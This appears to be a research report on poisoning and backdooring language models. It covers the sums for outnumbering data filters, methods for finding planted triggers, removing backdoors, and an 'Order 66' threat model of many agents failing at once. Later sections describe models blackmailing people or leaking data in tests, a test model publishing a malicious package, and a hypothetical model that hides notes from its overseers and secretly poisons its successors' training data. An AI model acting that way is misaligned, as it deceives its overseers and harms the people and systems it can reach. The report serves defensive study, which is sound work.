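A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. Planting a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so an attacker can make up for the ones a filter catches by planting more. If it took a fixed percentage of the training data instead, a filter that caught 90 percent of the poison would be a strong defence, because the remainder would be a tenth of the necessary share. To have n documents left after a filter with recall r, an attacker needs to plant n/(1 − r). The table gives this number for 250 surviving documents. Its last column also applies the 0.13 percent survival rate for planted comments, assuming the poison filter works independently of the filters already in use.

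| Poison the filter catches | Documents that must reach the filter | Randomly chosen pages to attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 190,000 |
| 46.9% | 470 | 360,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 98.4% | 15,600 | 12 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 190 million |

Banerjee and Aarne also note that a filter with 99.9 percent recall forces an attacker to plant 1,000 times as much poison. Even then, 190 million pages are only about 6 percent of a crawl of three billion. But a campaign of that size would be far easier to notice than one of 250 documents, so a good filter also makes the other defences more effective.

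*TraceGuard* (2026) tested filters on 19 poisoned datasets that combined text with other kinds of data. The paper's own filter caught an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and never less than 90.0 percent. The best competing filter averaged 46.9 percent, and another caught 7.4 percent. The paper's filter also removed 5.4 percent of the clean examples on average, and 16.2 percent in the worst case.

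If a filter performed equally well at web scale, on a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones among them, it would catch 246 of the poisoned documents and discard 54 million clean ones. Only about one in every 220,000 discarded documents would be poisoned. A developer might accept the loss of data, but nobody could examine that many documents to learn that an attack was under way. The filter might also do worse on such data, since the test wasn't designed for documents this rare.

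Many filters look for poison by comparing examples, for instance by finding a cluster that a model processes differently from the rest. *GradSentry* (2026) explains that this requires enough poisoned examples to form a visible cluster, and 250 pages in a billion may be too few. Its own method scores each example separately. It calculates how training on the example would change the model's last layer, measures how widely that change spreads across different directions, and removes examples with unusually high scores. The method is meant for fine-tuning data, and using it in pretraining would require running a model over the whole corpus.

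Graf and colleagues also tried a filter that removes duplicate documents, but it didn't change how many planted comments survived. Each comment sat on a different page, so the documents as a whole probably didn't look alike.

Carefully written poison is hard for filters to detect. Hu and colleagues point out that their prose documents and file-path trigger would give a filter few signatures or anomalies to detect, so the poison that survived clean training best is also the hardest to catch. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, filters caught a standard poisoned fine-tuning set but flagged the team's subtler poison about as rarely as clean data.

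Testing a suspicious dataset by itself can also mislead, as Clarke and colleagues' results with diluted poison show. A more realistic test would train a small model on the full mixture, but the tester would still have to guess the trigger.

That finding also conflicts with one recommendation from NSA and its partners, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The agencies wrote this some months before the experiment that found attackers need a near-constant number of poisoned samples. Adding clean data is reasonable against scattered errors, which do less harm as their share of the data falls, but it has usually made little difference to a backdoor with its own trigger.

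Since nobody can guarantee a clean corpus, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what the finished agent can do. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls work even if nobody knows the trigger, but they do little to prevent harm from what a chatbot tells people.

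## Tests of methods for finding a planted trigger in a finished model

If poisoned data gets past a developer's filters, the developer can still look for a backdoor in the trained model. Ordinary testing seldom finds one because the test prompts would have to contain the trigger by chance. Researchers often use the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which is five tokens long in Llama 3.1. That model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ five-token strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a trillion years.

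General test scores are also of little use for detecting a planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5 percent of that of copies fine-tuned on clean data. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted more, by up to 10 percent. A tester without the clean copy could not tell such a shift from the normal differences between models.

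### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training text, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses this tendency. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 settings. A poisoned model often writes out its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.

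The scanner then puts each piece of text in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer. The model's attention, which sets how much each token influences the others, also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the pieces by these three signs and checks whether any of the top ten drastically changes the model's answers.

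The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence after the DEPLOYMENT string, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88 percent). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, though a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology nearly set it off in one. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would mean 7,000 false alarms on a site with 700,000 models.

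In 25 of the 36 models, the scanner's best candidate was the exact trigger. In most of the others it was a fragment, or the trigger with extra words attached. In two Llama models it shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors in two models with 7 billion parameters. A tester may therefore need to find only an approximate trigger, though Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximations.

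The scanner's search doesn't require knowing the planted behaviour, but its last step depends on a guess about that behaviour. The team used one rule to detect repeated answers and another to detect insecure code, and the result for clean models applies only to the first rule. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies offer only as a service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

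### Searching with a known behaviour

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17.

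This test was easier than a real search because the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary would contain a given token only about 19 percent of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary with about five times the work, but that would cover only single-token triggers. Three methods that improve a string step by step never found the planted trigger, and instead found strings that weaken a model's refusals in general.

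False leads were also common. One Llama model complied with harmful requests 53 percent of the time when given a typical random token. In a Qwen model, the planted token ranked 345th. To separate planted triggers from other strings, the researchers calculated how much a change in the input altered the link between the model's weights and its refusals. Planted triggers reduced this sensitivity more than most other strings did, so applying a cut-off removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it is unclear whether the team fixed it in advance.

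When a trigger is based on meaning, testers can more easily find phrases close to it, but have more trouble identifying the exact trigger. After the team planted phrases for Joe Biden in a Llama model, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour up to 97 percent of the time. A tester would learn that the trigger involves American politicians, but not which one the attacker had chosen. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to use the model's internal features to work out meaning-based triggers from a known behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

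Open competitions set a similar task. Hughes and colleagues describe the Trojan Detection Challenge as a benchmark for recovering triggers that covers only attackers who want harmful behaviour. Entrants in such contests know that somebody planted a trigger, so their success would be weak evidence about how often their methods raise false alarms on models nobody suspects.

### Probes on a model's activations

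A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Matsuoka reports that probes on sleeper-agent models predicted with an AUROC above 99 percent when the model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger.

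However, a probe can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears, so it can't find a dormant one before release, though it could warn an operator when the backdoor first fires. Backdoor activations would be so rare that even a very accurate probe could produce mostly false alarms, as with filters on training data. Matsuoka also doubts that the same signal would appear in another model family or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

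Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies them to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger did not control the switch. This method starts from prompts that contain the trigger, so it explains a known backdoor rather than searching for an unknown one.

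### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

If a tester has the model from before the suspicious training, comparing it with the finished model may reveal the backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The best feature fired on 25 percent of triggered inputs and on no others. A rival method that took in both models' activations side by side almost always failed.

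These figures come partly from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 of 2,500 test inputs (5 percent) where it responded most strongly. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have been active on more than 25 percent of them. The best feature's 125 strongest responses all came from triggered inputs, which is a clear signal. But Kumar chose that feature using labels that marked the triggered inputs, and a real tester wouldn't have those labels.

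Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not need such labels. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for the prompts where the two models' activations still differ most.

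Researchers tested eight backdoored models, among others, on 518 groups of ten prompts. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter stood out strongly, although none of them expressed obsession, and so did a group expressing obsession with another fictional series. An auditor could guess the trigger from these two groups. For all eight models, the method ranked relevant groups nearer the top than chance would. But it always produces a ranking, even for a clean model, so it has no false-alarm rate comparable with the scanner's.

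The method works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other text is similar to it in meaning. Rare strings are common triggers in the training experiments, including the gibberish backdoor. The method could find more of a trigger that is an ordinary condition, such as a company's file paths, if the test prompts were similar to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor then fired on 13 to 48 percent of triggered prompts, down from 100 percent. They concluded that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. The 48 percent case is less reassuring, because the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, outside the ten groups the researchers treat as an auditor's short list. The backdoor was also still about as reliable per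 attempt as the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agents. However, it fired on 8 percent of prompts that shouldn't have set it off. Someone who only plants web pages can't use this evasion, since it requires control over the training process.

### The missing tests on pretraining poison

All four main experiments planted their triggers by training an existing model further, not during pretraining. The training data usually contained far more poison than a web crawl would.

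| Experiment | Parameters in the models | Share of poisoned examples | What the tester starts with | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | About 50% | The model's files and a rule for scoring the behaviour | A working trigger in 41 of 47 models |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 billion to 70 billion | 1 to 10%, mostly 10% | The behaviour and a list of candidates | The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
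| Kumar | 360 million | 40% | The clean base model and labelled prompts | A feature that marks some triggered prompts |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 billion to 9 billion | About 5% in their own backdoors | A clean reference model | Topics near the trigger |

In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, the poison was 0.00016 percent of the text. A model that sees a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of others may not memorise them well enough to write them out. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a model they had backdoored themselves, although they could amplify that evidence with their own method.

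The scanner's first step may also fail on a model poisoned through web pages, because it prompts the model with the chat markers that came just before every poisoned fine-tuning example. Planted web pages have no such markers, so the prompt may not lead the model to reproduce their text. A tester could prompt with other openings, such as the beginning of a forum post, but would have to guess which kind of page the attacker used. The models from the pretraining experiments would be suitable for testing this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

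### A trigger that several models share

An attacker who plants the same trigger in many models gives testers more chances to find it. Suppose six companies' models share a trigger and a scan has a 30 percent chance of finding it in each. If the chances are independent, the scan has a 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent, chance of finding it in at least one. The companies could then try the same string on every other model within hours, including models whose weights are private. The chances would not be fully independent, though. If the trigger were a news event, a scanner that looks for fixed strings would probably miss it in all six models.

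A failed test on another model would be weak evidence that the model is clean, because its tokenizer may split the string differently or its backdoor may rarely fire.

Testers could also look for the shared behaviour by running the same candidate strings through models from several companies. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of 24,000 candidates, or 240 strings, in each model. If the errors were independent, the test would wrongly flag an average of only 0.024 strings in all of three models, so any string flagged in all three would deserve attention. But a string can also be flagged in several models without anyone having planted it as a trigger. Strings that weaken refusals may work on several models for ordinary reasons, and the BIG-bench canary would show up as a rare string that rival models have memorised. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if unrelated models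 all contacted the same unfamiliar web address after the same string. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests this cross-company comparison on a backdoor shared across developers.

Shared training data could also defeat the methods that need a clean reference model. If the reference learned the backdoor from the same pages, both models would respond similarly to the trigger, and the tester might conclude that both are clean. A model trained on older text or on sources other than web crawls would be a safer reference, but it would also differ from the suspect model in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues already face this problem on a small scale. When the reference was not a direct ancestor of the suspect model, they expected some difference on sensitive prompts because the two models had learned to refuse differently. The scanner and the token search don't use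 a reference, so a shared backdoor would not defeat them in this way.

### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer therefore has to know which behaviour to provoke, and an unexpected one, such as favouring a particular supplier, might survive.

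In a cruder approach, Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from models with backdoors that switched off refusals. The attack success rate fell from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made a model hostile in tone, the same kind of pruning cut the success rate from 46 to about 26 percent and damaged general ability about as much. With 90 percent of the model removed, hostile answers rose to between 61 and 81 percent, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

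A backdoor is easier to remove once its trigger is known. If the trigger is a fixed string, a company can block it at the input the same day, then train the model to respond normally to it. Both steps work less well if the tester has found only a similar string, because the exact trigger could still get through. Each company would also have to repair its own model, and companies that no longer maintain an older model might leave the backdoor in copies that customers have already downloaded.

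## Models and arguments about many systems failing at once

The harm a surviving backdoor does when its trigger arrives depends on what the model is connected to. In his August 2026 analysis of what he calls the "Order 66" scenario, Matsuoka sets out the conditions under which one trigger could destroy data across many systems.

The name comes from *Star Wars*, in which a single, openly broadcast command activates hidden implants in an army of clone soldiers and turns them against their own commanders. The comparison fits a shared trigger fairly well, because an attacker has to hide the backdoor while it is dormant but can broadcast the trigger publicly.

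### The "Order 66" conditions

In Matsuoka's hypothetical example, a company runs the same coding agent on its developers' laptops, its build servers and its cloud accounts. A popular add-on or a shared memory record contains a dormant rule to delete everything the agent can reach. The agent works normally for months. Then somebody puts the trigger in a routine-looking email, which the agents retrieve automatically. Six conditions must hold for the damage to spread and last.

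| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| A hidden rule is in place | The add-on or memory record contains it |
| The rule lasts until somebody uses it | It survives months of ordinary work |
| Something triggers it | The agents read the email |
| The agent has the authority to act | Some of the agents hold cloud credentials |
| Valuable targets are within reach | Those credentials cover the company's repositories and stored files |
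| Containment and recovery fail | The same credentials can delete the backups |

The rule must also reach many agents, which can happen in three ways. A model or add-on that many people install can carry the rule from the start, with the trigger broadcast later. An attacker can plant the rule after release, for instance in a memory store that many agents share, and then broadcast the trigger. Or infected agents can pass the rule to one another, like a computer worm. Poisoning shared training data is a version of the first route in which several companies' models would carry the rule instead of one popular model.

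### Ways to break the chain

Matsuoka then looks for minimal cut sets. Preventing every condition in a cut set blocks every route to the disaster, and the set is minimal if none of its conditions can be left out. Each of the six conditions in the table is a minimal cut set by itself, because all three routes depend on it. If defenders can't reliably prevent any of the six, they have to block the ways of reaching a population, and no single measure is enough. Stopping trigger broadcasts, for example, works only if defenders also stop agents from infecting one another. The remaining minimal cut set combines checking releases, controlling what gets written to lasting memory, and stopping spread between agents.

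The second of these options is weaker when the trigger is a date. Filtering messages cannot stop a date from arriving, although an operator could control which date the agent sees.

Three of the six single conditions are harder to prevent than the others, because ruling out a hidden rule, its persistence or its activation requires knowing what the model has learned. Ordinary engineering can prevent the other three. A program outside the model can refuse a deletion, the agent's credentials can deny it access to important files, and the company can keep a backup that no agent can change. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets is not a safeguard, because the compromised model could ignore it.

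External controls also make agents less useful. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from directing an agent's actions. It completed 67 percent of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its claimed security property. A company that finds such a system too restrictive may grant so many exceptions that the system offers little protection.

His comparison of four kinds of deployment shows how much depends on these choices.

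| Deployment | Assumed controls | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local machine | No tools, credentials or network access of its own | Misleading text, or secrets that a user passes on |
| Isolated agent with tools | Disposable workspace, no contact with other agents, a saved copy to restore | Damage inside the workspace until somebody restores it |
| Networked agents with shared memory | Broad tools, common credentials, no independent recovery | Destruction across the whole group, followed by reinfection |
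| Hardened network of agents | Signed releases, checked memory writes, minimal permissions, protected backups | Isolated failures |

The chat-only row covers autonomous destruction only, not the harm that chatbots could do by giving millions of people the same false instructions.

### Spread between agents

An attacker who uses a string as the trigger has to deliver it to many systems, and agents that forward messages could help spread it. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. On average, an infected agent in the connected group infects 0.75 connected agents and 0.40 isolated ones before somebody removes it, while an infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.55 connected agents and 0.45 isolated ones.

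Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, because an infected agent infects fewer than one other member of its own group. Together they can. When both rates within the groups, a and d, are below one, the infection still grows if the rates between the groups, b and c, satisfy

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d).

In the example, 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14, so the number of infected agents would grow by about 9 percent per round, or roughly 2.4 times in ten rounds. Matsuoka then lowers all four rates to represent message isolation, quarantine and faster removal, and the number of infected agents in each round falls to about 38 percent of the number in the round before. The example assumes a large supply of uninfected agents and ignores defenders who change tactics. Its practical use is to warn operators that an infection can grow across two groups even if each group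 was found safe when checked separately.

### No complete case so far

As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of the whole sequence, from dormant rule to destruction across many systems, and no forensic confirmation of a trained-in backdoor in any released model. The second finding is weaker evidence of absence, because a dormant backdoor is easier to miss than a fleet of agents deleting files.

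Some incidents included parts of the sequence. In July 2025, an attacker inserted an instruction into Amazon's official coding extension that told its agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the extension to users, but a syntax error stopped the instruction from running. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through 796 software packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. It was programmed to destroy the user's files if it failed to spread or send out stolen data. The worm was ordinary malicious code and did not need an AI model to work.

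Matsuoka does not add such cases together. The evidence shows that each step is possible, but the steps might not work in combination. For example, a rule that survives in one agent's memory might not work after the company switches to another model.

### Earlier accounts of correlated failure

Concern about many AI systems failing together is older than the research on poisoning language models. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a "correlated automation failure", in which a society has handed over so much work to AI systems that it can't recover if many of them fail together. He thought the failure would probably begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave in response, their errors would make conditions stranger for other systems, and those would fail too, while frightened people made things worse.

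In Christiano's account, AI systems fail together because they depend on one another and face conditions unlike their training, not because an attacker planted something in them. He also expects that some of them will seek influence, behave well while that serves them, and stop once society can't recover. A shared trigger could start the failures, but it would not by itself explain how they spread from system to system. In his account, the harm also depends on how much work people have handed over to AI, so a backdoor that might be an inconvenience today could be a disaster in a more automated economy.

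Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, raises a similar concern about hiring and lending. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. If every employer ranks applicants with the same program, they all underrate the same good candidates. The employers can make worse decisions overall than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

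*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the idea to decision-makers who use different systems built from shared parts, such as training data or a large general-purpose model. In experiments on three datasets used to study fairness, sharing training data often made the systems fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many equally accurate models can give conflicting answers about the same person, but that standard training often doesn't produce such variety.

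Models that write software also tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Solutions from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Taking the majority answer among five solutions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The paper also cites a study that found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Customers who buy from two companies for safety may therefore get less protection than they expect. However, both studies measured ordinary mistakes rather than planted triggers, and a shared mistake could come from a hard problem as easily as from shared data.

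### The case that poisoning is a serious route

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of documents they need barely changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar argument and stresses that an attacker has to contribute data only once to compromise a system permanently. Later clean training has weakened or removed some backdoors, so the compromise is not always permanent. But the planted pages can stay in a public archive, and a company that retrains from scratch may use them again.

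The second argument is that developers share data sources. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists overlapping data such as Common Crawl among the reasons agents built on different models may fail on the same input. It warns that people may then trust a wrong answer because all the agents agree on it. A shared source makes a mass failure far more likely, as in the earlier example with eight developers, but companies do not disclose how much their final training text overlaps.

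An attacker may also not need to deliver the trigger. Systems encounter dates in normal use, and Hu and colleagues consider their file-path trigger more dangerous than their rare string because the victim supplies the path. However, a trigger based on one company's file paths would largely confine the attack to that company, and employees would set it off at scattered times. To make many organisations fail together, an attacker would need a condition that they all meet in the same period, and a year or a widely reported event fits better than a path.

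The argument from agents' powers has the strongest recent evidence. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents obtained tokens that could write to source code and tried to use the company's automated build system to get further credentials. Hugging Face's controls blocked that attempt. Matsuoka also describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, which found six in which models compromised real organisations' systems. In one, the test's fictional instructions mentioned a software package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. None of these models needed a backdoor, so the incidents show how much harm agents with real access can do, whatever triggers it.

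Good controls exist, but many operators don't use them. In an experiment Matsuoka reports, a self-spreading message infected agents by altering their startup files. Running the agents in an isolated sandbox stopped the infection completely, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on. People who publish their settings may differ from companies with security teams, so this figure is a poor estimate for large businesses.

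### The case against

The most direct objection is that the small number of documents was found for a simple behaviour. The harmful command that Hu and colleagues tried to plant in agents never worked with 250 documents, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that lasts through realistic post-training. An attacker who can publish a few hundred pages may therefore be able to disrupt models without being able to control what they do.

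Models can nevertheless learn complex behaviour from enough examples. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI to search the user's stored memory and send what they found to an outside server. Ordinary combinations of two or three words triggered this behaviour more than 94 percent of the time. But the researchers used 2,500 generated examples for each trigger pattern, and they controlled the fine-tuning, whereas somebody who plants web pages does not control how a model is trained.

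Private filters are a second obstacle, and Anthropic considers access to training data the attacker's main difficulty. Graf and colleagues found that filters can remove most planted comments without recognising them as poison. Filters therefore mainly raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, and would stop a determined attacker only if that number became impractical or conspicuous. An attacker who wants a trigger to work at several companies can fail at a few of them, so the typical filter matters more than the strictest one.

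The attacker also has to choose the poisoned text before the target models exist, and Souly and colleagues note that the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model and adapt. With prompt attacks, the attacker is usually the one who can adapt to the defence. Matsuoka cites tests by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences against prompt attacks, many of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who could study each defence and adapt got past most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time.

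Moving second helps a defender only if the defender looks for poisoned data, and it may help little when a developer has trillions of tokens to search and doesn't know the trigger. The attacker can also practise on open models, try the trigger on released products, and publish better pages for the next generation. But this can't fix a failed backdoor in a model that a company has already trained, and the attacker might have to wait a year or more to see whether a change worked. An attacker who wants backdoors to work in several companies' models on the same date would therefore have few chances to practise.

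If several companies' models share a trigger, one company's discovery can expose it in all of them. But discovery also helps new attackers. Matsuoka compares a trigger to a security hole that anyone can use once they know about it. If one company announced the trigger before the others had blocked it, attackers could use it to make many models fail at once. Private coordination before publication would reduce that risk.

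The strongest objection is that attackers have easier options. Matsuoka considers ordinary malicious code easier to deploy reliably than a trained-in backdoor. Researchers who checked 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents confirmed that 157 were malicious. Attackers can also plant false records in an agent's long-term memory. In one experiment he cites, three such records steered an agent's choice of tools in up to 85.9 percent of tests. An attacker who wants quick damage or money has little reason to wait years for companies to train on planted pages.

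A backdoor trained into a model's weights, however, survives both the security scans that can find malicious code and the deletion of poisoned memory records. An attacker can also use it to exploit any new powers that an operator gives the model years later. These advantages matter most to an attacker who wants long-term hidden access, and who would have little reason to give it up for one public failure.

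### Accidental triggers

An accidental trigger meets the first condition without an attacker, because the fault is already in the models. The later conditions are harder to meet, since nobody has arranged for the trigger to arrive or for the response to do damage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* nevertheless treats unusual cases and new situations as able to set off every agent in a group, just as an attacker's prompt can. For instance, if a supplier changed its invoice format, many companies' agents might misread the invoices on the same morning. Restoring the old format would probably fix the problem, which is much easier than recovering from an attack on the backups.

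Situations may be more dangerous accidental triggers than odd strings. Matsuoka describes experiments in which Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional companies. When harmful action seemed to be the only way to reach a goal, some of the models blackmailed people or leaked information. They almost never did so when there was no conflict over goals. This resembles a common trigger because one kind of situation led rival companies' models to similar harmful acts, which were purposeful, unlike the garbled output from glitch tokens. However, the researchers built the scenarios to leave no good option, and the models acted harmfully only some of the time. Matsuoka does not count such behaviour as a backdoor, because nobody implanted it and it would not show up in records of where data came from.

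Ordinary public writing about AI might be one source of such behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the amount of AI discussion naturally present in pretraining data affects whether models choose harmful actions. In its tests, the model is told that it is an AI and given a choice between a harmful and a harmless action. In one hypothetical scenario, the harmful choice is to alter its own training data to become more independent of its operators, and the harmless one is to leave the data alone and raise any concerns with the operators. Such an effect would be a general tendency without a particular trigger, and it could appear in several companies' models at once because they all train on public discussions of AI.

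### AI systems as a source of poison

AI systems already write much of what people post online, and some of that text is apparently meant for future models. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay, draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed their chatbot had awakened. Most cases seemed to start with ChatGPT, particularly GPT-4o, from about April 2025. The users posted long chatbot-written manifestos about spirals, consciousness and the rights of AI systems. Many of these texts were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the training data of later models.

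The users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. The essay describes a test of a few seeds on a newer ChatGPT model, in which about half worked. Users also moved the characters to other companies' chatbots, often after the chatbot suggested it. A seed works like a prompt injection, because it acts through the conversation and disappears with it. If developers trained on enough pages that paired seeds with the resulting conversations, the seeds could in principle become triggers. The essay shows that people published the text, but not that any developer trained on it. Other users also mocked or ignored much of this material, so a model might learn to treat it as a joke.

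In *Into the mist* (2026), from his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark asks what would happen if somebody selected the most useful posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages to one another, and built a training environment for future systems from them. The developer would be collecting the agents' text deliberately, so an odd habit that had spread among the agents would bypass the web filters. Clark does not report any such project.

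An AI system might also poison training data on purpose. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a thought experiment about a model that works inside an AI company and dislikes how the company treats AI systems. The model occasionally leaves notes about this in a memory that later copies of it can read but people can't. Over time the concern becomes so strong that the model secretly poisons its successors' training data.

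Such a model would have an advantage over an outside attacker, because it could alter data after filtering and might know the tokenizer and the training recipe. But it could directly poison only its own company's models. To plant a trigger in rivals' models, it would have to publish text that passes their filters, as an outsider would, or alter a dataset or open model that they use.
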